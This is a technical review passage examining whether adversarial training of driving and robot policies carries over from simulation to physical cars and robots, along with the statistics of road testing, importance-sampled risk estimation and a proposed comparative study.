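The experiments give good reason to expect that adversarial training will improve a weak policy against unfamiliar attacks, and some reason to expect the same in recorded near misses. A deployed system has already learned most of what these policies gained from adversarial training, and its remaining failures may be of other kinds. Testing whether a strong policy would benefit would mean repeating the cross-test with one that already rarely crashes. That test would need far more than 100 scenes, since a policy that crashed in one scene in 1,000 would probably get through all 100 with or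 without adversarial training.

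## Whether simulated failures and gains reappear on physical vehicles and robots

The cross-tests of CAT, SAGE, SEAL and ADV-0 were all run in simulators, so they can't show what carries over to physical cars. That depends on whether the failures and improvements seen in simulation also appear on physical hardware.

Simulated failures and the gains from training on them can each carry over to real vehicles without the other. Suppose a simulated car skids because its tyres have too little grip, and the policy learns to brake earlier. The real car wouldn't have skidded, but braking earlier may still help on a real road in the rain. Or an adversary may find a weakness that the real car also has, and the policy may learn to avoid the failure with a swerve that only simulated tyres can manage. A simulator that predicts real failures well is therefore useful for testing, but its accuracy alone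 doesn't show that training in it makes a real car safer.

### A hesitating pedestrian on a test track

Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, checked whether simulated failures recur with a full-size car. They used one kind of scene, in which the car turns right at a junction while a pedestrian crosses, stops partway and then carries on. Three numbers defined each test: how long the pedestrian waits before starting to cross, how far they walk before stopping, and how long they pause.

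A program drew 1,294 combinations at random and ran them in a detailed simulated copy of GoMentum Station, a test track in California. A test failed if the car's centre came within 2.5 metres of the pedestrian's centre. The front bumper is 2.1 metres from the car's centre, so a pedestrian straight ahead at that limit is about 40 centimetres from the bumper. About 2% of the tests failed.

Fremont and colleagues then ran seven of these tests on a physical track. A Lincoln MKZ running Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving system, drove each test two to five times while a motor pulled a dummy pedestrian across the road.

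| Result in simulation | Tests | Track runs | Unsafe track runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failed | 2 | 8 | 5, including one collision |
| Passed, but close to failures | 3 | 10 | 1 |
| Passed comfortably | 2 | 5 | 0 |

If the simulated results were unrelated to the track results, a split this uneven would occur by chance less than 1% of the time. That calculation assumes the 23 runs are independent, but the eight in the top row come from only two tests.

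The simulator was much worse at predicting individual runs. In one test, the car passed in simulation, where its centre stayed 5.85 metres from the pedestrian, but it came within 1.94 metres in one run on the track. The other two track runs were safe, at 5.73 and 6.36 metres. In another test, the distance on the track varied from 3.4 to 14.4 metres.

Some of this variation came from the equipment. The motor had no suitable automatic trigger, so someone started the dummy by hand at the end of a countdown. The simulated car also turned more sharply than the real one, perhaps because the simulator did not model a slight uphill slope properly. Even identical simulations produced different paths, because of either Apollo or the way it exchanged data with the simulator. Fremont and colleagues concluded that their simulator could not yet support guarantees about the real car.

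Replaying the track data also showed why the car had failed. In four of the six unsafe runs, Apollo kept switching between yielding to the pedestrian and trying to go first. In the run that ended in a collision, it failed to detect the pedestrian for at least a second. Another unsafe run of the same test resulted from a planning error, so one situation exposed two different faults, and the simulated failure may have involved only one of them. This may not matter much for testing, since the situation was worth trying either way. It matters more for training, because practice in a simulator can correct only the faults that the simulator reproduces.

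The program sampled these tests at random. An adversary searches for whatever makes the policy fail, including errors in the simulator, so the share of failures that recur on a track could well be lower for adversarial scenes than the five in eight found here.

Eight people needed half a day to set up the equipment and another half-day to complete about 25 runs, which helps explain why such comparisons are usually small.

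### A model car with altered camera images

Stocco, Pulfer and Tonella (2021) used a one-sixteenth-scale car in *Mind the Gap!*, which let them run many more trials. The car had to follow an 11-metre indoor track with no other traffic. They altered its camera images, so their results are more relevant to sensor faults than to other vehicles cutting in.

The study used three neural network designs and trained each one twice, once on laps that a person had driven on the physical track and once on laps in a simulated copy. Each of the six resulting networks could drive 50 laps without leaving the track. In the main experiment, each network drove 95 laps with camera images damaged in 19 ways, such as blur, snow and low contrast, at five strengths. It drove another 12 laps under a deliberate attack, in which a computed pattern added to the camera images pushed the steering to one side.

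The table compares each physical lap with its simulated counterpart. Severity depends on whether the car left the track, whether it recovered, and how early it failed.

| Change to the images | Same severity | Worse in simulation | Worse on the physical car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Damage (285 pairs) | 58% | 15% | 27% |
| Deliberate attack (36 pairs) | 56% | 44% | 0% |

With damaged images, about the same number of laps failed in simulation (197) as on the physical track (206). But the simulated car recovered more often, leaving the track for good in 152 laps, compared with 191 for the physical car. The deliberate attack caused more failures in simulation (32 of 36 laps) than on the physical track (22 of 36).

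Stocco and colleagues suggest that real images are noisier and more varied, which disrupts a precisely computed pattern. A traffic adversary's attacks might fail in a similar way if they depend on exact timing. In that case, some simulated crashes would become harmless passes on a real road, while ordinary bad conditions would be worse than in simulation.

However, the physical and simulated cars used the same three network designs trained on different images, so some of the mismatches may reflect differences in training. The experiment therefore doesn't directly test what happens when the same trained network moves from a simulator to a physical car.

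Simulation also gave false confidence, since 25 of the 86 configurations that succeeded there failed on the physical track. Stocco and colleagues found that they could predict many of these failures from the network's uncertainty, which they measured by switching off parts of the network at random and recording how much its steering varied. Physically testing only the 42 configurations with high uncertainty would have caught 21 of the 25 failures. This seems a sensible way to decide which simulated successes to check, although they tried it only on a very simple track.

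### Measuring whether test results agree

The survey by Lambertenghi and colleagues suggests that much of the literature does not examine the full consequences of the reality gap. Of the 235 studies, 76% try to reduce the gap, and 94% report a way to measure it or validate a remedy. But only 61, about a quarter, use measures from more than one of four categories: sensor readings, the driving system's behaviour, vehicle dynamics and safety outcomes.

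On the model car, the steering angles in simulation and reality were statistically indistinguishable, but the cars' positions on the track differed. A researcher who measured only steering would have wrongly concluded that the simulator was accurate.

Lambertenghi and colleagues also stress that realistic content alone does not show that a simulated test and a physical test would have the same result. This applies to the recorded rare events in ADV-0's experiments, since nobody has checked whether a policy that avoids a near miss in those scenes would also avoid it in a physical car.

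For comparing training methods, how the policies rank matters more than their exact failure rates. If a simulator overstates every policy's crash rate by the same factor, a developer can still use it to choose the best policy. The model car gives a little evidence on whether the ranking in simulation holds on a physical vehicle. The table shows average severity, from 0 for a successful lap to 15 for the worst failure.

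| Network design | Damaged images, simulated | Damaged images, physical | Attack, simulated | Attack, physical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAVE-2 | 6.0 | 8.2 | 15.0 | 15.0 |
| Chauffeur | 6.9 | 8.9 | 5.1 | 0.0 |
| Epoch | 9.2 | 9.4 | 13.8 | 8.1 |

The simulator ranked the three designs correctly both with damaged images and under attack, even though DAVE-2 was the best in the first case and the worst in the second. Three designs are too few to establish much. A convincing study would compare how a dozen or more driving policies, including some trained against an adversary, rank in a simulator and on a track.

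### World Engine on a production car

The policies in the cross-tests were weak, so they did not show whether a good driving system would gain from practising dangerous scenes. *World Engine* reports an experiment that started with a much stronger system, Huawei's Advanced Driving System, which runs on more than a million vehicles. Its developers trained the base model for this experiment on over 80,000 hours of driving from more than 100 cities. They then used World Engine's method to rebuild failed scenes and vary the traffic in them, without a learned adversary.

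They first tested the result in simulation by feeding artificial sensor data to the computer used in the production car. Each test lasted about 20 seconds.

| Simulated test cases | Event | Change from the base model |
|---|---|---|
| Rare cut-ins (643) | Cut-in collisions | −45.5% |
| Rare cut-ins (643) | Dangerously short time to collision | −13.4% |
| Rare interactions (1,206) | Collisions at intersections | −24.1% |
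| Rare interactions (1,206) | Collisions with pedestrians and cyclists | −15.8% |
| Common driving (10,986) | Collisions with stationary objects | −20.0% |
| Common driving (10,986) | Collisions with moving objects | −13.2% |

The 45.5% fall in collisions was measured in simulation, and only for cut-ins. It is easy to mistake for a result from Huawei's cars in use, because the tests ran on production hardware and the announcement puts the number next to a road test. The project page for *World Engine* labels the figure as simulated but omits the restriction to cut-ins, so a reader could take it for the fall in collisions overall. In common driving the fall was 13 to 20%. These are relative changes, so a fall of 45.5% could mean ten fewer collisions (from 22 to 12) or a hundred fewer (from 220 to 120).

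The results are still encouraging. The stronger base model failed in a smaller share of its training scenes than the nuPlan model, but practising those scenes reduced its collisions. Collisions in common driving also fell, which is some evidence that ordinary performance did not get worse. But none of the six measures covers needless braking or progress, and in the nuPlan experiments one version of the policy raised its success rate largely by driving shorter distances.

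The developers then drove about 200 kilometres in Shanghai. The car covered a 65-kilometre route of urban motorways and elevated roads twice in daylight, and a 70-kilometre route through town once at night. The safety driver never had to intervene with the improved model and intervened once with the base model.

That intervention happened when a driver in the next lane began to merge without noticing the test car approaching from behind. Instead of responding, the base model tried to accelerate, and the other driver had to abandon the lane change. When the improved model met a similar merge, it adjusted its speed early and passed without trouble.

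The training was supposed to help with this kind of cut-in, so the example fits the simulated results. But a difference of one intervention is far too small to establish that the improved model is safer. The two models also faced different drivers, who may not have merged in the same way. Re-enacting one cut-in on a closed track, as Tian and colleagues did in Shanghai with physical cars, would give both models the same test.

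Even a clear improvement on the road would not show which part of the method caused it, because the production tests compare only the base model with the full method. Some of the gain might have come from extra training on the rare recordings rather than from the generated traffic.

### A full-size car trained without an adversary

In *Learning Interactive Driving Policies via Data-driven Simulation* (2021), Wang, Amini and colleagues moved a policy from a simulator to a full-size Lexus without further training. The policy steered from camera images while the car drove at a set speed. The simulator used about 90 minutes of recorded driving. It shifted the recorded images to match the simulated car's position and drew another car into them.

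The other car followed an automatically generated path and did not try to cause a crash. Wang and colleagues list generating difficult cases with an adversary as future work.

In 63 physical trials, the Lexus had to pass a car ahead at about 15 kilometres per hour. The safety driver intervened three times, each time while the Lexus was overtaking a moving car from the right.

The intervention rate was about 5% on the track, compared with 13% and 17% in two simulated environments. The lower rate doesn't mean that the policy drove better in reality, because any overlap between the cars counted as an intervention in simulation, while a person decided when to take over on the track. More than half of the physical trials also used a stationary car, which is easier to pass.

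The failures are more informative than the rates. In one, the Lexus cut back in too early after the other car had left the camera's view. Wang and colleagues suspect that the camera had shifted slightly since its calibration, which might explain why overtaking from the right was harder. A one-degree shift changes the policy's estimate of where a car five metres ahead is by about nine centimetres. Training against a traffic adversary would be unlikely to prepare a policy for such a shift, since the adversary moves the other cars but does not alter the camera.

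In *VISTA 2.0*, Amini, Wang and colleagues (2021) likewise moved policies from simulation to a full-size car without modification, and found them more robust than policies trained only on real recordings. Simulated practice can therefore help a physical car, but neither project used a learned adversary, so their success isn't evidence that training against one would help.

### A learned adversary in a model city

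Chalaki, Beaver and colleagues (2019), in *Zero-Shot Autonomous Vehicle Policy Transfer*, trained driving policies against a learned adversary and then ran them on 1/25-scale physical cars in a model city at the University of Delaware. Two groups of cars approached a roundabout from different directions. The policy set the acceleration of the lead car in each group, and the other cars followed the Intelligent Driver Model. The goal was to reduce delay for all the cars.

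At each step, this adversary output 22 numbers. Two altered the policy's acceleration commands, and the other 20 altered the positions, speeds and distances the policy observed. The adversary did not control traffic either. Chalaki and colleagues also trained policies with random noise in place of the adversary, and one with no disturbance.

| Training | Average travel time | Trials | Crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
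| No learned policy | 23.6 s | 47 | 0 |
| No disturbance | 22.8 s | 32 | 0 |
| Random noise in observations | 23.0 s | 18 | 0 |
| Random noise in actions | 23.1 s | 37 | 0 |
| Random noise in both | 25.8 s | 26 | 0 |
| Adversary altering observations | 21.4 s | 26 | 10 |
| Adversary altering actions | 22.1 s | 23 | 0 |
| Adversary altering both | 22.1 s | 29 | 0 |

The three policies trained against an adversary had the shortest travel times on the physical cars. The fastest of the three was the only policy that crashed, with ten crashes over 26 trials. It accelerated especially hard, and its two cars ran into each other.

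The policy's reward helps explain this, because it penalised delay, standing still, jerky driving and speeding but had no term for collisions. The adversary's reward was the negative of the policy's, so neither was directly trained to avoid or cause crashes. The policy became faster, which the reward encouraged, and in one case much more dangerous.

The other two adversarially trained policies were about 3% faster than the policy trained without disturbance. This difference is small, and the number of cars in each group varied randomly between trials.

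*Simulation to Scaled City* (Jang, Remer and colleagues, 2018) reports an earlier experiment in the same model city. A policy trained without noise caused severe slowdowns, while one trained with random noise controlled the merging acceptably. In Chalaki and colleagues' experiment, however, the noise-free policy had a shorter travel time than all three policies trained with random noise. Even in a small city where motion-capture cameras track every car, the benefit of disturbing a policy during training seems to depend on the details of the experiment.

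### A robot that learned to hold on

The evidence from other robots is stronger. In *Supervision via Competition*, Pinto, Davidson and Gupta (2016) trained a physical two-armed robot against a learned adversary. One network chose where and at what angle to grip an object. If the robot picked the object up, a second network tried to dislodge it by choosing either one of 15 ways to shake the arm or one of 36 ways to snatch the object with the other hand.

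The robot tried to lift ten objects it had never handled, ten times each. It succeeded in 68% of attempts without adversarial training, 80% after training against shaking, and 82% after further training against snatching. The robot trained without an adversary had learned from a comparable amount of data, so extra practice does not explain the difference.

Training against an adversary improved ordinary grasping in these tests, where nobody shook or snatched the objects. Pinto and colleagues explain that a sensor in the gripper counts a weak grip as a success, and the adversary exposes the weakness. Similarly, a driving reward that penalises only crashes counts a near miss as a success. An adversary that turns near misses into crashes could teach the policy to leave more room.

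The robot improved on five objects and did equally well on four, but its success with a hand tool fell from ten attempts in ten to six. Training also took place on the physical robot, so the gains did not have to transfer from a simulator. A full-size car can't learn from thousands of real crashes the way a robot can learn from dropping thousands of objects.

### Attacks on a walking robot

In *Rethinking Robustness Assessment*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested whether failures and improvements found in simulation reappear on a physical robot. They attacked the walking policy of ANYmal, a four-legged robot. The team that won the DARPA Subterranean Challenge, a contest for robots in tunnels and caves, had used the same policy, which rarely failed in the real world.

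Their adversary could send awkward steering commands, falsify the robot's estimate of its own tilt, and push its feet. They kept each of these within a realistic range and limited how fast it could change. For example, they capped the tilt error at three degrees. On a flat indoor floor, the robot's real tilt error, measured against motion capture, peaked at close to three degrees.

In the test on the physical robot, the adversary used only commands and tilt errors, because the researchers could not reproduce its pushes accurately. The attack toppled the robot both in simulation and in reality when the errors could reach three degrees, but failed in both when they were limited to two. The simulator had therefore predicted the weakness and roughly how large an error was needed to expose it.

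Shi and colleagues then trained the policy further in simulation, giving the adversary a 5% chance of replacing the usual random disturbances. New adversaries trained against the improved policy could not topple the robot in simulation or in physical tests, even with tilt errors of up to five degrees. On a wet whiteboard and a soft mattress, the physical robot soon lost its balance with the original policy but kept it with the improved one.

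Ordinary performance hardly changed, with the average error in following speed commands changing by less than 0.01 metres per second across four kinds of simulated terrain. Lechner and colleagues' physical robot, however, became much less useful after training for robustness, so the loss of ordinary performance evidently depends on the method and the task. Shi and colleagues warn that using the adversary too often can make a robot overcautious, which agrees with VILTA's results in driving.

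In simulation, they trained a simpler walking policy to resist an adversary that could push the robot towards one side only. A new adversary that could push both ways toppled the robot again, mostly by pushing in the direction the first one could not, so the policy had become robust only to the attacks it had met.

The other experiment varied the adversary's reward. When Shi and colleagues rewarded the adversary for lowering the policy's whole return, as ADV-0 does, the robot walked badly but never fell. The adversary did make the robot fall when they rewarded it for causing falls. Nie and colleagues, however, found that attacking the whole return produced better driving policies, so neither reward is always best.

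The hardware evidence consists mostly of whether the robot fell at each attack strength and demonstrations on difficult ground, rather than failure rates over many trials. The physical attacks took place on flat ground for safety. Even so, this is the most complete test described here. An adversary found a failure in simulation, the failure recurred on hardware, training in simulation removed it, and a new adversary could not bring it back.

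### Newer work on legged robots

Researchers have since tried adversarial training on two-legged robots, including humanoids in *Keep on Going* (2025). *Robust RL Control for Bipedal Locomotion with Closed Kinematic Chains* (2025) reports how long a robot stayed upright while forces acted on its torso. A policy trained with an accurate model of the robot's leg linkages lasted 8.48 seconds on average, and adding adversarial training raised this to 9.71 seconds. A policy trained without the accurate model lasted 4.77 seconds. The paper calls adversarial training essential, but on these figures the more accurate model made a bigger difference.

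*ADAPT* (2026) gives a humanoid robot's policy a running estimate of the outside forces on its joints instead of relying on an adversary. In simulation, this helped the robot keep walking as commanded under a force of 40 newtons, which was within the training range, and under 60 newtons, which was outside it. *ADAPT* also tests the physical robot with weights of one to four kilograms on one hand, the heaviest of which was outside the training range. A driving policy has no comparable sensor for what another driver is about to do.

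### Why pushes may transfer better than drivers

As with the simulated runners, practice at resisting pushes can prepare a robot for slips and heavy loads. Pushes, slips and loads all act through forces, which can be described with a few numbers and follow the same physics in a simulator as outside it.

Engineers can also measure how large such disturbances usually are. Shi and colleagues could compare their three-degree limit with a real robot's errors, which gave them some evidence that the set F in the max-min objective contained the disturbances the robot would meet. Engineers have no similar way to measure the most surprising thing a driver might do.

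Drivers also react to the policy, unlike the floor a robot walks on. They may cut in more often on a car that has learned to leave a large gap.

A robot that is pushed has to regain its balance, and the correct response usually doesn't depend on who pushed it or why. But when another car drifts towards the lane line, its driver may be merging, avoiding a pothole or looking at a phone. Each calls for a somewhat different response, though the first second of movement can look the same.

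Physical disturbances still pose difficulties. The simulator needs an accurate model of the robot's body, and Shi and colleagues could not reproduce their adversary's pushes on hardware. Transfer is also easier to demonstrate on a robot that researchers can catch before it falls than on a car at motorway speed.

The robot results are therefore better evidence about how driving policies handle physical disturbances than about how they handle other drivers. These disturbances include changes in tyre grip, gusts of wind, brake delays and a camera that has shifted by a degree, and engineers can measure their usual range. An adversary that varied them would be more like the one that attacked ANYmal than CAT or ADV-0 is. Developers could test this approach without modelling human drivers, by training one policy against such an adversary and another with random variations, then driving both on a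 wet track.

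## How much road evidence would settle the question

Driving on public roads avoids the simulator's errors, but showing that one policy is safer than another takes a great deal of driving. *World Engine* reports a Shanghai road test with no interventions in about 200 kilometres, compared with one for the base model. The paper presents this as evidence that the safety gains carry over to real driving, but a test this short can establish very little.

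### What 200 kilometres can establish

If interventions happen independently at an average rate of λ per kilometre, their number follows a Poisson distribution, and the chance of none in 200 kilometres is exp(−200λ). That chance is 5% when λ is about 3/200, or one intervention every 67 kilometres. A 200-kilometre run without interventions therefore rules out, with 95% confidence, only policies with a higher intervention rate than that. A policy that averaged one intervention every 100 kilometres would still complete such a run about 14% of the time.

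The comparison between the two models is even weaker. If two equally good models drive the same distance and one intervention occurs in total, it is equally likely to happen to either. Even five interventions to none would miss the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance, because five coin tosses all land the same way about 6% of the time, so it would take at least six to none to pass.

### How far the policies would have to drive

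For larger counts, a simple formula compares two policies that have driven the same distance:

z = √2 × (√a − √b)

Here a and b are the event counts for the two policies. The formula works because the square root of a Poisson count varies by about the same amount whatever the average, unless the average is very small. If z is above 1.96 or below −1.96, two equally good policies would produce a difference that large less than 5% of the time.

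A researcher planning a test also wants a good chance of detecting a real improvement. For an 80% chance, the expected z has to be 1.96 + 0.84, or 2.80. If the better policy has r times as many events as the base policy, the base policy must drive far enough to have about

N = 2.80² / (2 × (1 − √r)²)

events. The table applies this to three reductions. The first is the simulated fall in cut-in collisions for Huawei's system, and the last is the simulated fall in its collisions with moving objects in common driving.

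| Reduction to detect | Expected events, base policy | Expected events, better policy | Distance per policy at one event per 200 km | Distance per policy at one event per million km |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45.5% | 57 | 31 | 11,000 km | 57 million km |
| 25% | 218 | 164 | 44,000 km | 218 million km |
| 13.2% | 840 | 729 | 168,000 km | 840 million km |

A large company could easily run the shortest of these tests. With ten cars per policy, each driving 200 kilometres a day, it would take less than a week. But the rate of one intervention per 200 kilometres is based on a single event, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from one per 36 kilometres to one per 8,000.

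Crashes are much rarer than interventions. At one crash per million kilometres, detecting the largest reduction in the table would take about six months with a thousand cars per policy, each driving 300 kilometres a day. Both policies would have to stay unchanged during that time, but Waymo's recalls alone changed its software three times in about a year. At Waymo's rate of injury crashes, detecting the same reduction would take about 170 million miles across the two policies, well over half of the driverless miles its cars had covered by June 2026.

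These distances also assume that events are independent. Seven Waymo cars entered closed lanes on the same day in May 2026, which is closer to one independent event than to seven. If events typically came in groups of three, the test would need about three times as much driving.

### Making danger common and correcting for it

Importance sampling can cut the amount of testing enormously. The test makes danger much more common than it is in real traffic, then multiplies each outcome by a weight:

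weight = probability of the scene in real traffic / probability of the scene in the test

Suppose one real scene in 10,000 is dangerous, and a policy crashes in 20% of dangerous scenes and never in ordinary ones. Its crash rate is 0.0001 × 0.2, or 2 in 100,000 scenes. In 10,000 real scenes, a tester would expect one dangerous scene and probably see no crashes.

If the test makes one scene in ten dangerous, 10,000 scenes will include about 1,000 dangerous ones and 200 crashes. Each crash is weighted by the natural frequency of dangerous scenes divided by their frequency in the test, which is (1/10,000)/(1/10), or 0.001, so the 200 crashes count as 0.2. Dividing by 10,000 scenes gives 2 in 100,000, which matches the crash rate in natural traffic. Seeing 200 crashes in natural traffic would take ten million scenes.

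Ordinary scenes also have a weight, 0.9999/0.9 or about 1.11, so a crash in an ordinary scene counts as much as 1,111 crashes in dangerous ones. The weighting gives proper importance to crashes caused by needless braking, which the adversarial test in the over-braking example missed.

Without weights, the crash rate in this example would be 2%, a thousand times too high. Raw rates can also put policies in the wrong order, as in this invented comparison:

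| | Share of real scenes | Share of test scenes | Policy A crashes | Policy B crashes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild cut-in | 1 in 10,000 | 5% | 10% | 20% |
| Violent cut-in | 1 in 1,000,000 | 5% | 80% | 10% |
| Raw crash rate | | | 4.5% | 1.5% |
| Weighted crash rate | | | 1.1 in 100,000 | 2.0 in 100,000 |

B looks three times as safe in the raw results, but it would crash nearly twice as often on real roads.

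The crash rates under attack for CAT, SAGE, SEAL and ADV-0 are unweighted, so they aren't estimates of risk. Adding weights afterwards couldn't turn CAT's rate into one, because CAT always uses the highest-scoring path. Every other path has zero probability in the test, even if it is common in real traffic.

### A learned adversary that estimates risk

Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, trained an adversary to do this kind of sampling. They started with a model of natural traffic built from driving data collected in Michigan. Every tenth of a second, their program checks whether any car could soon collide with the vehicle under test. If so, it picks the most threatening car and a dangerous manoeuvre for it, and a neural network sets the probability that the car will make that manoeuvre. All the other cars drive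 naturally. The weight for a whole drive is

W = Πₖ P(uₖ | sₖ) / q(uₖ | sₖ)

where sₖ is the traffic situation at step k and uₖ is what the surrounding cars do next. P is the probability of that behaviour in natural traffic, q is its probability in the test, and Π multiplies the ratios for all the steps. Whenever traffic behaves naturally, P equals q and the ratio is 1. Changing one car at a few moments keeps the product under control. If every car behaved unnaturally at every step, a handful of drives with huge weights could dominate the estimate.

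CAT and ADV-0 choose traffic that makes the policy fail, while this network's reward favours a precise estimate of the crash rate. Because dangerous moments are rare, Feng and colleagues left out of training the time steps with no prospect of a crash, which made up 99.8% of the total in their basic experiment.

They also found that the network underestimated the crash rate if it learned only from drives it had controlled itself, because it couldn't learn about crashes caused by manoeuvres it never tried. They solved this by collecting the training drives with a fixed rule that gave the dangerous manoeuvre a 1% chance. An adversary used for training could easily miss crashes for the same reason.

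In the basic experiment, a simulated vehicle drove 400 metres on a two-lane motorway. It crashed in 0.32% of drives with the adversary, about 20,000 times its rate in natural traffic. After weighting, the crash rate estimated with the adversary agreed with the estimate from natural traffic. Reaching a 30% margin of error took an average of 91,000 drives with the adversary and 190 million without it. But a 30% margin is too wide to detect a 13% improvement.

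Feng and colleagues then tested a physical Lincoln, driven by the open-source system Autoware, among virtual cars on two test tracks in Michigan. The estimates reached the same precision after 156 tests on the motorway track and 117 on the urban one. The researchers calculated that natural traffic would have required more than 20 million tests on each.

However, the track tests used a simplified traffic model, because even the accelerated method would otherwise have taken around 10,000 laps. The car's braking and steering were real, but the crash rates apply to the simplified virtual traffic, not to Michigan's roads.

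### Matching the traffic to real crash records

The weights also depend on P, the probability of each behaviour in real traffic, which is hard to know for rare events. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* describes a way to check it against crash records. Simulated drivers sometimes fail to notice a nearby car for a while, and the program adjusts how often they make each type of error until the mix of crashes resembles the real one. After this adjustment, the simulated drivers had 2.93 crashes per million miles, compared with 3.00 in Michigan's records.

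This is a better check on rare events than a good fit to ordinary driving. But it covers only crashes among human drivers, who may behave differently around an automated car. Matching the number of crashes also doesn't prove that the seconds before each crash are realistic.

*Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* reports that Autoware crashed about once every 330 miles in this traffic, roughly 1,000 times as often as human drivers. At that rate, a tester could count 57 crashes in about 19,000 miles of unweighted simulation, so this system hardly needed an accelerated test. Accelerated testing would be far more useful for a policy that crashes as rarely as people do. The test also gave Autoware the true positions of the other cars, so it could not reveal crashes caused by faulty perception.

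### When the weights fail

The weighted estimate is correct on average only if the test can produce every real scene in which the policy might crash. Suppose one real scene in 50,000 contains a flooded road, and the policy crashes in half of those scenes. Floods add 1 in 100,000 to its true crash rate. A test without floods misses these crashes, and running more tests makes the tester more confident in an estimate that is too low.

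A test that includes floods also needs data on how often they happen, because the weight of each crash in a flood depends partly on that frequency. If the model of natural traffic gives floods a probability of zero, those crashes get a weight of zero and add nothing to the estimate. Feng and colleagues mainly varied vehicle movements and road layout. They suggest adding conditions such as weather, which would require large-scale data on those conditions.

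If the test produces a danger too rarely, most sets of tests would contain no example of it. The estimate of the risk would then be too low, and nothing in the results would reveal the mistake. *Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation* (2020) warns that sampling methods that treat the tested system as a black box can underestimate rare risks in this way.

In *Repeatable and Reliable Efforts of Accelerated Risk Assessment in Robot Testing*, Capito, Castillo and Weng (2024) questioned how consistent the results are. They examined NADE, an earlier method that Feng, Yan and colleagues (2021) introduced in *Intelligent driving intelligence test for autonomous vehicles with naturalistic and adversarial environment*. They ran it 100 times on the same policy and got 100 different estimates. The number of drives reached nearly 90,000 for this policy but only about 4,000 for worse ones.

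Some variation between estimates is normal, since each random sample gives a slightly different answer. But a regulator would want to know the cost of a test in advance, and one laboratory could pass a car that another fails.

Weng, Capito and colleagues (2025), in *Rethink Repeatable Measures of Robot Performance with Statistical Query*, changed the rule for when to stop testing and rounded the results to shared values. Both trials gave the same answer in 95 of 100 pairs, with about one-eightieth as many drives as NADE had used on average. Their guarantee requires an upper limit on how much any single drive can add to the estimate. They set this limit far above any contribution they had observed, but a type of crash that the test missed might still exceed it.

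The time saved varies too. In overtaking scenarios, *Adaptive Safety Evaluation for Connected and Automated Vehicles with Sparse Control Variates* (2022) found that NADE was only 14 to 18 times as fast as testing in natural traffic.

### A study that could decide between the three views

None of these methods compares policies trained with and without an adversary, but researchers could combine them in a study that does. They would make two copies of one strong driving system and give both the same amount of further training on scenes from the same traffic generator. A learned adversary would choose the first copy's scenes to make it fail. The second copy would train on varied, realistic and solvable scenes that were not chosen to make it fail. The original system would be the baseline.

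The researchers would freeze all three policies before anyone recorded the test incidents, so that no incident could end up in the training data. They would also decide in advance which incidents to include, for example every crash and near miss that cameras captured in one city over six months. The incidents should involve other vehicles, such as human-driven cars, because incidents from a fleet running one of the policies would mostly be that policy's own failures.

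All three policies would then drive through every incident in simulation. Because they face the same incidents, any comparison between two of them depends only on the incidents where one fails and the other doesn't. If the second copy alone failed in 30 incidents and the first alone failed in 10, a split at least that uneven would arise by chance about 0.2% of the time. A few hundred incidents might therefore reveal a difference that would take millions of kilometres to see on the road.

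Next, testers who did not know which copy was driving would re-enact a random subset of the incidents on a track. The subset should include simulated successes as well as failures, since the simulator could be wrong about either. Testing two copies three times each on 40 incidents would take 240 runs, or about ten half-days at Fremont and colleagues' pace. If the simulator and track results matched for one copy in 36 of the 40 incidents, the true rate of agreement would probably lie between 76% and 97%.

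Physical tests of this kind are already possible with commercial cars. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* reports that a Tesla passed all ten tests against a dummy car and a dummy child, which were mounted on robotic platforms low enough for a car to drive over. Even if these tests had been a random sample of such situations, ten passes would rule out only failure rates above about 26%, at 95% confidence.

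### Driving the policies on real roads

Recorded incidents can show how a policy copes with danger, but not how often it gets into danger or brakes for no reason. They may also differ from most crashes. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* cites a study in which over 90% of crashes involving automated vehicles had no unusual road conditions and no dangerous behaviour beforehand.

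So the study would also need matched driving on public roads. Each car would get one of the two copies at random each day, so that both copies met similar streets, weather and traffic. Safety drivers, who would not know which copy they had, would record interventions and traffic violations, and the cars would log hard braking. Researchers would need to judge whether each hard stop was necessary, because a system can avoid collisions and still overreact. Autoware avoided a collision in all 36 of its simulated cut-in tests but overreacted in 81% of cases.

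If interventions were as common as in the Shanghai test, about 11,000 kilometres per copy would be enough to detect a large difference. Estimates of the crash rate would have to come mostly from weighted simulation, corrected using track results.

*Sim2Val* (2025) shows how to get a precise estimate from less real driving. It pairs real scenes with simulated copies and uses the differences in their results to correct the average from a larger set of simulations. At intersections, 138 real scenes used this way gave as precise an estimate of the closest distance to another vehicle as 807 real scenes alone, because the real and simulated distances were very closely correlated. The method would be much harder to use for crashes, since there would be few real ones to pair with simulations.

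### What each outcome would mean

| Result | View it would favour |
|---|---|
| The adversarially trained copy fails less than both other policies in recorded incidents, on the track and on the road, without more needless braking | Robustness carries over |
| Its advantage over the original disappears outside the adversary's scenes, or extra failures in ordinary driving cancel it out | Robustness does not carry over |
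| Both copies improve on the original, and the copy trained without an adversary does at least as well | Scenarios should be realistic and solvable |

A finding of no difference would support the sceptics only if the study was large enough to have detected a worthwhile improvement.

The results could also differ by type of incident, so researchers should report each type separately. The adversarially trained copy might do better when a car cuts in or a child runs into the road, but no better at closed lanes or floods. The optimists would then be right only about dangers that come from other road users' movements. Researchers would have to choose the types and the main comparison in advance, because if they compared 20 types, about one would probably look significant by chance. They would also need enough events of each type to compare.

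Many of the parts already exist. The code for *World Engine* and NADE is public, and *World Engine*'s code can rebuild recorded scenes. Tian and colleagues have re-enacted a recorded cut-in with physical cars. The missing part seems to be a strong driving system in two versions that differ only in whether an adversary chose the training scenes.

A university could run the simulation and track parts of the study, but it might have to use a weak system. Autoware, one of the most accessible, failed tests of eight out of 14 basic driving skills. The road part would need a company with a fleet that would leave both copies unchanged until the driving was finished.
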